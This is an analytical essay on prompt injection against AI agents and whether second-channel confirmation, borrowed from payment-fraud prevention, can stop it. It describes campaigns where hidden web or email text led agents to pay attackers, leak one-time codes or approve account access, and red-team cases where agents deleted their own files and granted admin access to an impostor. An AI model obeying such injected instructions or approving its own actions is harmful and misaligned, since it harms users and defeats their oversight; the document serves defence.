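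Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks in which the agent worked a browser through screenshots than on tasks in which tools returned text. Anthropic's models have shown a similar gap. VentureBeat, drawing on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two settings differ in more than the use of screenshots, so screenshots alone may not explain the gap.

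Safeguards had a larger effect in an earlier browser test, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

By July 2026, the models had improved again. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in agent tasks were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. In the Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and, according to The Decoder, 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

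### How 0 of 720 and 47% can both be true

Much of the difference between Trajectory Labs' zero and the 47% measured on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the image study by Chen, Tsai and colleagues comes from how the attacker prepared. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on Opus 4.7 and then tested whether they transferred to other models. In the image study, the attacker practised on the same model, with the same picture and question, until an attack worked. Even between models of the same generation, transfer to GPT-5.5 cut the rate from 47% to 20%.

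The two studies also counted successes differently. Trajectory Labs counted every try, while the image study counted a goal as reached if any of up to 1,600 tries succeeded. With one unadjusted try per goal, the figure for Opus 4.7 would have been 4%.

The models were different too. The Claude models with the zero result are newer than Opus 4.7, which Trajectory Labs left out of its reported results because it had used that model to tune the attacks. The image study also put the malicious picture in the user's message, while Trajectory Labs' browser tools returned pages as tool output. Safeguards explain little of the gap, since the Claude models resisted almost as well without the automated approver.

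Which figure is more relevant depends on the attacker. The transfer test is much like an attack by someone who leaves text on many websites without knowing which agents will read it, while the image study is closer to an attack on one company by someone who can buy access to the same model. Trajectory Labs' result does not show how well Opus 5 would resist 1,600 attempts aimed at it.

### Attacks found in the wild

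Attackers outside the laboratory have so far used simpler methods. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake software documentation site contained instructions, invisible to human visitors, for coding agents to buy a three-dollar licence key by sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. The attackers had raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them.

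Zscaler sent its own agent to the site in a sandbox, using 26 models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. The test shows that the attack can work, but not how many real agents have paid.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model was fooled when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, which gave the models evidence that the attacker did not control.

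Some attacks use the agent to persuade a person. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the security company Barracuda describes emails that carry an ordinary lure for the reader and a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant. If the reader overlooks the email, the assistant's summary may present it as legitimate or urgent. In another example, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to include in its summary a false task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send the money without the agent making any tool call. Barracuda's recommendations include human approval for payments and supplier changes. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

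### Video

A video combines pictures and sound and can run for hours, so an instruction could take up a tiny part of it. Researchers have studied video much less than web pages or still images. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that puts the same kinds of injected instructions into images, video and audio. The user asks a question about the file, and the instruction tells the model to print a random string. The models have no tools, so the benchmark measures whether they obey the instruction but not what harm could result.

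Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, ran the benchmark on Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model that accepts all three kinds of input. The table gives their results for the 3-billion-parameter version. The "Followed" column includes partial compliance, and the other columns show how often the model answered the user's question correctly.

| Medium | Followed the injection, no defence | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack, no defence | Correct under attack, ARGUS | Correct under attack, ERASE |
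|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 29% | 38% | 20% | 37% | 39% |
| Audio | 18% | 61% | 26% | 33% | 60% |
| Image | 5% | 52% | 43% | 50% | 54% |

Video looks by far the most dangerous here, but the size of the gap depends on the model. The version with 7 billion parameters followed 19% of the instructions hidden in video, 12% of those in audio and 9% of those in images. Lu and colleagues had found almost no difference between video (30%) and images (27%) on an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B.

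Both defences in the table brought the rate at which models followed hidden instructions close to zero, but they work differently. ARGUS uses activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes its input. Lu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use these to tell whether the model was following the user or the attacker, with nearly 100% accuracy. The classifier also supplies a direction *v* that separates the two cases. When ARGUS detects an injection, it adds α*v* to the activations, where α sets how strongly this pushes the model towards the user's instruction. If the model still seems to be following the attacker, ARGUS replaces its answer with a refusal.

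ERASE, the method of Hong and colleagues, trains a model to answer as if the injection were absent. During training, a frozen copy of the model receives the file with the injected part replaced by silence, black frames or a white patch. The copy being trained receives the attacked file and learns to predict the same next words as the frozen copy. After training, the model does not need to be given the injection's location.

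Hong and colleagues also measured how far an injection still influences a model that does not obey it. Let *Q* be the model's probabilities for the next token when it receives the attacked file, and *S* its probabilities when the injected part is blank. Their measure is

*D* = ½ [KL(*Q*‖*S*) + KL(*S*‖*Q*)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *D* is zero if the injection makes no difference. On audio, it was 6.26 without a defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. ARGUS thus stopped the model from carrying out the instruction but left it almost as strongly affected, which fits its low share of correct answers on audio. It also carried over badly to other work. On a set of school mathematics problems with no injection in them, the version trained on audio refused to answer 96% of the time.

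ERASE avoids these drawbacks, but its near-zero rates were measured on a fixed set of attacks, and Hong and colleagues state that they have not tested it against adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign's training method also scored close to zero in their comparison, although Nasr and colleagues had defeated it on text with an adaptive search. ERASE's training also assumes that the injected part occupies its own region of the picture or stretch of the recording. An instruction blended into content that the user needs would be harder to blank out.

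The video results in *MMA-SafetyBench* cover more capable models, but all 191 cases come from 13 source videos. In each case, the forged message appears in the last frame the agent retrieves. An attack counts as successful if the agent's answer does what the message asks, for example by returning the attacker's link. Neither team let a video trigger a real tool call, adapted an attack to the model it faced, or tested whether a person watching the same video would notice the instruction.

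## What fraud prevention means by checking through a second channel

The defences tested on images, sound and video try to recognise a malicious instruction or to keep the model from following it. Banks and companies that use out-of-band verification assume that some forgeries will look perfect, so before paying they confirm the request through a second channel that the forger is unlikely to control. Out-of-band verification covers several checks that work differently and protect against different frauds.

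### Calling a supplier back

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details for the next invoice. The sender may be a criminal who is imitating the supplier's address or who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox. In the second case, the address is correct and the email can mention real orders.

In a call-back, the clerk looks up the supplier's phone number in the company's own records and calls it before using the new details. The clerk asks whether the supplier requested the change and reads out the new account number. The company updates its records only if the supplier confirms, and it may also require a second employee to sign off.

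The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has long recommended checking requests through a second channel. Its 2017 public notice, *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam*, advises businesses that check by phone to use "previously known numbers, not the numbers provided in the e-mail request". A number in a forged email leads to the forger, who will confirm the request. For the same reason, IC3 tells businesses to forward the message to an address they type in or pick from their address book instead of pressing "Reply". It also recommends agreeing on the phone check early in the relationship and outside email, so that an intruder in the mailbox can't intercept the arrangement.

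A call-back protects a company mainly because the number comes from the company's own records, and using a telephone matters much less. IC3 notes that the fraudulent request can arrive by phone or fax. A clerk who checks such a request by phone is still safe if they hang up and dial the number on file. But the call-back fails if a criminal has already persuaded the company to change that number.

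### One-time codes

A one-time code helps protect an account even if someone has stolen its password. After the user enters the password on a website, the service sends a short random code to the user's phone. Entering the code on the website shows that the person logging in can also read messages sent to that phone.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the user to possess and control the phone or other device used for such a check. The device must communicate with the service over an independent "secondary channel". The service can send a code to the device for the user to enter on the website, or the website can display a code for the user to type or scan into an app on the phone. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes, and the service must limit wrong guesses.

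Two channels can be independent even if they end on the same device. NIST accepts this as long as the device doesn't leak information between them without the user's participation. It doesn't accept email as the second channel, because a password alone may be enough to open a mailbox, and attackers can intercept or reroute messages.

A login code does not verify what the person will do once logged in. Even if the code is correct, malicious software can then change the payee of a transfer.

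### A code that fits only one payment

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that applies "strong customer authentication" must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a PIN; something the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. For remote electronic payments, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, which the regulation calls dynamic linking.

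In a typical banking app, it works as follows:

1. The payer enters a transfer of €2,400 to Harlow Printing on the bank's website.
2. The bank sends these details to the app on the payer's registered phone, which displays the amount and the payee.
3. The payer approves with a PIN or fingerprint, and the app computes a code from the details and a secret key stored on the phone.
4. The bank checks the code against the payment it is about to make, and carries out the payment once.

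The regulation leaves the formula to the banks. One standard way to build such a code is

*c* = MAC(*k*; amount, payee, *n*),

where *k* is the secret key, *n* is a number the bank has never used before, and MAC (a message authentication code) is a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The bank, which also holds *k*, repeats the calculation with the payment in front of it. If someone has changed the payee or the amount along the way, the two results differ and the bank refuses the payment. Because *n* is new each time, an old code is useless.

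The calculation would achieve little if malicious software could display Harlow Printing while the phone approved a payment to somebody else. The regulation therefore also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees. Banks must also ensure that a breach of one element doesn't compromise the others. When the elements or the code depend on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must take precautions, including running the sensitive software in a separate, secure environment.

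Even as written, the dynamic linking rules have limits. For a batch of transfers, the code has to match only the total and the list of payees, not how the money is divided among them. Banks may also skip strong authentication for some payments, including those of up to €30 (within limits on how many can follow one another), repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank, and payments that the bank's analysis rates as low-risk. Payments to anyone on the customer's list of trusted payees can also go through without a new check, although the customer must authenticate to add someone to the list.

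### Asking the sender and asking the account holder

A call-back checks whether the claimed sender really sent the request, while a one-time code or a linked payment code checks whether the account holder wants the action. A different person answers in each case, so one can miss a fraud that the other would expose.

| What has happened | The claimed sender, reached on a known number | The account holder, asked by the bank |
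|---|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen password orders a transfer | There is no sender to ask | "No, I didn't order that" |
| A forged email changes a supplier's account number, and the clerk believes it | "No, we didn't send that" | "Yes, pay it" |
| A real investment company plans to disappear with the money | "Yes, that's us" | "Yes, pay it" |

In the forged email case, dynamic linking would work as the regulation intends, but the money would still go to the criminal. The clerk would see the criminal's account on the screen and approve it, because the clerk means to pay that account. In the investment case, both people answer truthfully, but the payer still loses the money.

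The same distinction applies to agents. If a voice in a meeting recording tells an agent to email the budget to a stranger, asking the user should be enough, because the user never wanted that email. But if somebody has altered the account number on an invoice, the user may well approve the payment, because they do want to pay the invoice. Only the supplier can say that the number is wrong. An "Approve" button shown to the user therefore checks only whether the user wants the action, unless the user also checks the details with the sender.

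### What the fraud figures show

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, provides the best evidence on strong authentication. It analyses data from payment providers across the European Economic Area (EEA). In 2024, card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. When the other payment provider was outside the EEA, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

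The payments in these comparisons differ in other ways, so the ratios do not measure the effect of authentication alone. But several exemptions from authentication are for payments expected to carry little risk, so the higher fraud rate without authentication strengthens the evidence that authentication reduces fraud.

Credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another) show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among the authenticated ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks mostly authenticating large or risky transfers, while the exempt ones include payments between a customer's own accounts, which criminals have little reason to target. Fraud of all kinds made up about 0.001% of the value of credit transfers.

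The kind of fraud matters more here than the rate. Criminals manipulated the payer into sending the money in 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023, and in 74% in 2024. Authentication can't detect this manipulation, because the right person is approving the payment on the right phone. In announcing the report, the EBA (2025) says strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, and calls for new measures against manipulation.

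The split is similar in Britain. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking trade body, distinguishes unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into making it. In 2025, unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million.

Authorised fraud divides along the same lines as the table above. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone legitimate but the money goes to a criminal. The forged supplier email is an example. Losses from such invoice and mandate scams fell to £41.3 million, the lowest since 2020. All redirection scams made up just under a quarter of authorised losses, down from more than half in 2020. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person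 is the fraudster. These losses rose by 35% to £437 million.

UK Finance gives a plausible reason for the difference. Warnings and "confirmation of payee", in which the bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account, may catch a redirected payment. But a victim who trusts the person running an investment scam is likely to pay despite any warning. The 2025 figures may include losses from earlier years and miss some from 2025, because victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened, and UK Finance counts a loss only once the fraud is confirmed.

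Call-backs have much less evidence behind them. IC3's 2017 notice describes businesses with robust internal checks as "highly successful" at deflecting these frauds, but gives no rate. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) still recommends using a secondary channel to verify any change in account details. Despite years of this advice, IC3 recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025, more than from any other type of crime except investment fraud. The figure doesn't distinguish companies that never called from companies that called and got a false answer, so the case for call-backs rests mostly on reasoning about how they work.

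### How the checks fail

A criminal can take over the second channel. In SIM swapping, the criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, and the victim's codes then arrive on the criminal's phone. CyberScoop lists SIM swapping among the five cyber threats most often reported to IC3 in 2025. NIST restricts the use of codes sent over the telephone network and advises services to look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

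Criminals often find it easier to get the code from the phone's owner than to attack the phone. A criminal might set up a fake login page, or call the victim and pretend to be the bank. The victim types in or reads out the code, and the criminal enters it on the real website before it expires. The code passes every technical test because it is correct, recent and unused. NIST therefore classes out-of-band authentication as "not phishing-resistant".

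According to UK Finance, criminals use codes obtained in this way to make a purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Even so, the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to the added authentication. But the number of cases rose by 11% in 2025, to almost 3.8 million, so criminals seem to be partly making up for the smaller amounts by committing fraud more often.

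Dynamic linking makes relayed codes less useful, because a code for one payment won't work for another. The criminal has to get the victim to approve the criminal's own payment while the screen shows the real amount and payee. This is harder than asking for a six-digit code, although the European figures on manipulated payers suggest that many criminals manage it.

Many services used to ask users to tap "Approve" on their phones, sometimes after comparing two numbers. An attacker with the password could trigger one request after another until the user approved one to make them stop. NIST calls this "authentication fatigue" and no longer accepts the compare-and-approve method, because users may approve without comparing anything. The user must now copy the code from one channel to the other, which is difficult to do by accident and impossible for someone who has no login page open. Picking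 the right number from a short list doesn't count, since the user could guess it. NIST also recommends limiting how many requests a service sends.

#### The Arup video call

A second channel can also make a fraud more convincing. Fortune (2024) reported that in early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup sent criminals HK$200 million ($25.6 million). The fraud began with a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the University of Hong Kong's news item *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), the employee at first suspected a phishing email. The employee stopped doubting after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues.

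Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Hong Kong police said the criminals had imitated voices using video and audio from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The videos were pre-recorded and did not interact with the employee. Dezeen reports that the fake finance chief asked for 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and that the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. According to the South China Morning Post, the city's police had not seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme before.

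The email and the video call were different media, but the same criminals controlled both. The call was worse than no check because it removed the employee's correct suspicion. Calling the finance chief on a number from Arup's directory would have reached the real person, and contact with headquarters eventually exposed the fraud, after the money had gone. A request from the bank to confirm the payments would probably have changed nothing, because the employee meant to make them.

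### The case for agents as an argument

Many agents already ask for approval before they act. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. They conclude from human logins and payments that someone who takes over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and that the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs.

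Kodathala and colleagues present these as necessary conditions, and they list harms that such an approval does not prevent. A person may knowingly approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully. Information may leak through things the agent is allowed to read without asking, and an action may reach its target without passing through the software that asks for approval. With these cases included, the argument that confirmation makes agents safe from hidden instructions has four premises:

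1. **The channel is independent.** Neither the agent nor the author of the untrusted content can read it, write to it or answer on it. This would be false of a text-message code if the agent can open the user's messages.
2. **The approval fixes the exact action.** It is valid for one tool call with its full arguments, and not, for example, for everything the agent does in a session.
3. **The approver judges the action correctly.** They accept it only if it is harmless and the user wants it, even if it is the thirtieth request of the day.
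4. **Every harmful effect passes through the check.** This includes effects that involve no obvious action, such as a summary that misleads its reader.

If all four are true, an instruction hidden in untrusted content cannot cause harm through the agent. Every harmful effect has to pass through the check, so the action behind it needs approval. That approval can only come from the real approver, because the channel is independent, and it applies only to the exact action the approver accepted. An approver who judges correctly will refuse a harmful action, so the agent cannot carry it out.

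The conclusion needs all four premises, and each one fails in some kind of payment fraud. After a SIM swap, the channel is no longer independent, even if the code is tied to a single payment. A relayed login code comes from the genuine user over a genuine channel, but it doesn't specify what the criminal will do with the account. The victim of an investment scam uses their own phone to approve exactly the payment that the bank makes, but is mistaken about it. Exemptions let some payments through unchecked, and the EBA reports that new types of fraud often target them. For instance, transfers to payees on a trusted list had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers as a whole.

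Call-backs also belong under the premise about judgement. A user looking at an altered invoice may have no way to tell that the account number is wrong, however clearly the screen displays it, and can judge correctly only after asking the supplier. The premises can also conflict. Checking more actions leaves fewer gaps but produces more requests, and people may then look at each one less carefully.

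Banks don't need any of the premises to hold perfectly. They can tolerate a low fraud rate, partly because someone can often repay the loss. In the first year of Britain's reimbursement rules for authorised fraud, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered, according to UK Finance. But if an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, a refund can't undo the disclosure.

If each of the four premises held in 95% of attacks, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81% (0.95⁴). An attacker who can choose a method would do better than this average suggests by targeting the weakest premise.

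## Whether the agent or the hidden instruction can reach the confirmation channel

The first premise requires a channel that neither the agent nor the author of the untrusted content can read, write to or answer on. Users can't always tell whether they have one. A text message goes to a phone, but many people also see their messages on the computer where the agent works. Testing the premise means listing everything the agent can access, then checking whether an approval could come from any of it.

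### What the agent can reach

Kodathala and colleagues call this list Reach(*A*), where *A* is the agent. It covers the agent's memory and input, all the tools it can call and the results they return, everything it can read or write (including its chat with the user), the computer it runs on, and any password or key stored there.

Let *U* be an honest user and Δ an exact action, such as a payment with its amount and recipient. An approval is independent if, for every attacker who controls Reach(*A*) and has realistic computing power,

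Pr[some Δ runs that *U* has not approved] is negligible,

which means so small that no feasible number of attempts would help. A standing permission from the user counts as approval if it covers Δ. The definition also excludes an approval that an attacker can use for a different action, which is the subject of the second premise.

This test depends on where an approval comes from rather than its type. A passkey or code generator normally counts as something the user has, but if it is on the agent's computer, the agent may be able to use it, and the approval adds no independent protection.

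The definition assumes that the attacker has complete control of the agent, which a hidden instruction rarely gives. This worst-case assumption is reasonable for a safeguard meant to work after the model has failed to resist. But the definition covers only attackers who work through the agent. A criminal who takes over the user's phone number by SIM swapping is outside Reach(*A*), so a channel can pass this test and still violate the premise.

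### One payment, five ways to approve it

Suppose a hidden instruction has led an agent to request a €900 payment to a stranger, and the payment software is waiting for approval. The user would refuse if asked. The table applies the definition to five ways of asking for approval.

| Form of approval | Could the agent produce it? | Could an outsider produce it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's chat | Yes | Yes, by posting as the user |
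| A spoken "yes" | Yes, if it can play sound near the microphone | Yes, by playing a voice nearby |
| A button on a screen the agent operates | Yes, by clicking it | Not without access to the computer |
| A system dialog on the same computer | Only if the dialog accepts the agent's clicks or the agent controls the system | Not without access to the computer |
| A passkey on another device | Only if it can operate that device or register a passkey of its own | Not without the device |

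In the chat design, the agent writes the question and reads the answer. If the payment software relies on the agent to report what the user said, the agent can report a "yes" without asking the user.

A spoken answer arrives through the same microphone as any hidden audio, and the attacks on voice agents described earlier often succeeded while the user was talking. Recognising the user's voice would help, but Liu and colleagues point out that attackers can fool speaker recognition and that enrolling voices in advance is impractical for agents that serve many users or passing ones.

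An approval button inside an app the agent can control fails as a confirmation because the agent can click it like any other button. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says that ChatGPT can read what is on the screen, click and type in the apps and websites a user allows.

#### The trusted path

A system dialog can be much stronger, depending on how the operating system handles it. Malicious programs used to imitate the Windows login window to steal passwords. Windows NT countered this by having the user press Ctrl-Alt-Del before logging in. The operating system handles this key combination itself, so the window that follows is genuine.

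Security engineers call such a connection a trusted path. It lets a person communicate with trusted software without another program imitating either side or changing what passes between them. For an approval dialog, the user must see the system's own dialog, and the system must accept an answer only from the user, so that the agent can't approve its own actions. The system can enforce this, for example, by ignoring clicks that other programs generate.

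#### A passkey on a phone

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device keeps control of the private key and signs with it only after a check such as a fingerprint or PIN. The service keeps the public key and uses it to verify the signature.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system of this kind, called ASU. The agent sends its payment request to a gateway, which is software on a separate computer that decides whether to carry out actions. The gateway gives the agent only a reference number and shows the payment on the user's phone, which signs the approval. The agent never sees the approval page and can't compute the signature, so it can't approve the payment on the user's behalf.

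This works only if the gateway has the right public key. An agent that registered a passkey before the user did could approve its own payments. When Kodathala and colleagues removed the protection for registration from their mathematical model of ASU, an automated proof tool found this attack. ASU therefore requires a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's channels, to register a user's first passkey.

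### When the agent runs the phone or the mailbox

A second device helps only while it stays outside Reach(*A*). If the user gives the agent access to the phone, the agent may be able to open and accept the approval request. It may also be able to read a code in one app and type it into another. NIST's rule for login codes forbids this kind of leak between channels.

Agents that work across a whole phone are already on sale, as the test of the Doubao phone showed. A fingerprint or face check is harder for such an agent to pass than a button, because the agent can't supply a finger or face by tapping the screen. But if the phone accepts a PIN instead, the agent must never have seen that PIN.

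Email is a more common weakness, because many people want an agent to handle their email and many services send codes and password resets there. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration against Perplexity's Comet browser by researchers at Brave, a rival browser company. When a user asked Comet's agent to summarise a public page, a comment on the page got the agent to open the user's email, copy a one-time password and post it where the attacker could see it.

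*ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product the company has since retired, warns of a similar attack. In its example, a malicious comment tells the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website. Losing a reset code can be worse than losing a login code because the attacker may be able to change the password.

Connecting an agent to a mailbox can weaken approvals on other services. If a payment service lets people replace a lost passkey through an email link, an agent that reads the mailbox may be able to get around the passkey. The recovery process, like the approval itself, has to be out of reach of both the agent and the hidden instruction.

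### Agents that checked with the wrong account

An independent confirmation channel matters just as much when the agent checks who is giving it orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a group of OpenClaw agents. The agents had their own email accounts, used the chat service Discord and could run commands on their own servers.

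In one case, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, correctly refused to comply. But they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account and treated the reply as proof. The reply was genuine, but an impostor in control of the account would have answered the same way.

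The agents also discussed the email and took their agreement as further support, although both relied on the same Discord account. When the researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph, one agent objected that the sender controlled that too. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound, but it would also have shut out a real owner who had lost both accounts. Companies that use call-backs avoid this problem by recording a phone number before anything goes wrong.

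Another agent failed more seriously. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the user ID was not the owner's and refused. When the researcher opened a new private chat under the same false name, the agent accepted the name as proof of identity, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

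Storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but Shapira and colleagues note that other services may not offer such a reliable identifier. Kodathala and colleagues point to a third case from the same study, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both times, the non-owner who had requested the reset answered.

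These cases show that an agent can be suspicious, ask for confirmation and still learn nothing, because the answer comes from the party it suspects. They are individual cases, so they don't provide a failure rate, and the attackers wrote to the agents directly instead of hiding instructions in a page or recording.

### Agents that grant access themselves

Many online services have a consent screen, where an account holder decides whether to let another company's app access the account. The service treats a click on "Approve" as the account holder's decision. Hossen tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to click "Approve".

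The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 and used a browser that the test service treated as signed in. In the main scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A note on the page described an access request as holding up the work and linked to the consent screen. Without a defence, the agents approved the request in all 53 runs.

In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks. In all 20 runs, the agents registered a web address from the page to receive the account's billing events. In 92 runs with a harmless page, they never sent either kind of request.

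The 73 successes in 73 runs came from a small set of pages, each with a direct and visible note. On another version of the consent pages, a less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4. The test service required only a click, and Hossen did not test services that require the user to verify again with a password or a second device at this point. The study therefore shows that a click in a signed-in browser is poor evidence of the user's approval, but it does not show that stronger checks fail.

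Hossen added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise access, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. Moving the check from the model to the service worked much better. Before the agent opened any page, the service received a list of what the user's task allowed, and it refused everything else. The agents sent the malicious request in all 70 runs, and the service rejected every one. It also allowed the authorised action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

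The list was easy to produce in this test because authorised tasks followed two fixed forms. Turning ordinary requests into such a list would be harder, and a mistake could block a wanted action or allow an unwanted one. A real service would also have to recognise that an agent was controlling the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to.

Blocking the agent's click did not stop the hidden instruction from reaching the user. In 49 of the 53 consent runs with this defence, the agent's final answer listed approving the access request as a next step. A user who followed that advice would personally approve the request on the genuine consent screen. The user may therefore be acting on the attacker's instruction even when an independent channel proves that the approval came from them.

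### What current products offer

Companies that make browser agents already ask for confirmation at many points. Their documentation describes several kinds of check, some of which depend on a model detecting that it should stop.

#### Google

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes when Google's browser agent asks the user for confirmation. A fixed check against a list triggers a confirmation before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites. The agent also needs permission before Chrome signs in with a stored password, which the model can't access directly. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or let the user complete the step. This last check is less certain because it depends on recognising that the action is consequential.

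A separate model also reviews each proposed action and can veto it. It is given information about the action but not the unfiltered web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent may ask the user to take over for payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. These requests appear in the same browser the agent works in, which has access to every site the user is signed in to. Google says these safeguards do not guarantee protection and the user is responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases.

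#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the first, the user approves each action or, in an older version of the side panel, a plan. In the second, which is the default in the newer side panel, Claude checks its own actions for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and sometimes asks the user. The third skips approvals.

In every mode, according to the guide, Claude needs explicit permission to grant authorisations or change permission settings, and may not make purchases or create accounts. The rule on authorisations covers the kind of click that Hossen studied. Anthropic does not explain in the guide whether fixed software or the model itself enforces these limits, which matters if a hidden instruction has already influenced the model.

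#### OpenAI

OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer instead of the user's own. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and it asked for confirmation before actions that might be hard to undo or might create a financial commitment.

A newer version of OpenAI's page adds a secure sign-in form and tells users to complete any two-factor steps. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the password goes directly to the remote browser and that the model can't see it. The browser then saves cookies that can keep the user signed in. Sending the password this way protects it, but the agent still has a signed-in session.

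OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that ChatGPT asks the user before making purchases or sharing personal information. This confirmation is less independent if an agent that can click in desktop apps can also click on the request.

OpenAI's payment feature comes closer to an independent approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that agents can buy things with payment tokens, without seeing the user's card, and that each purchase requires a Face ID check. The feature launched first for US Pro subscribers in November 2026. A hidden instruction can make the agent request a purchase, but the agent can't complete the Face ID check for the user.

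#### Tools for building agents

Businesses can also build their own agents with common software kits, but the approval steps in these kits are less separate from the agent. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such kits. One had no built-in approval step, and they judged that the agent could reach the approvals in the other nine, mainly because the approval code runs in the same program as the agent.

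That judgement is based on the kits' designs, not on a successful attack on each one. A hidden instruction influences what the model writes, but this does not automatically give the attacker control of the surrounding program. An agent that can run any command on the computer might be able to tamper with its approval code, but an agent whose only tool looks up orders may have no way to do so.

### Whether a second device adds anything

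The best experimental evidence does not directly support using a second device. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that used no phone or signature and showed the same approval screen on the agent's own computer. They ran scripted attacks and replayed others from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents.

The phone itself made no measurable difference to the attack success rate. The versions with and without it had the same rate in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo comparison. The other three combinations differed because ASU had an option to allow similar actions later, which the version without a phone did not offer.

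Kodathala and colleagues' experiments assumed that the dialog on the agent's computer was trustworthy. The simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so it could not show a false dialog or hide the real one. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption guarantees that the dialog is as good as a phone. They also excluded attacks on the phone. Because they used simulated approvers, the results don't show whether people read a request more carefully on a separate device.

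The excluded threat matters most for agents that operate a whole desktop or can install and run programs. Such an agent may be able to answer an ordinary dialog, and malicious software it installs might change what the user sees. A phone the agent can't operate would then add real protection. The phone's signature also lets someone else verify later that the user's device approved the action, which a click on a local dialog doesn't.

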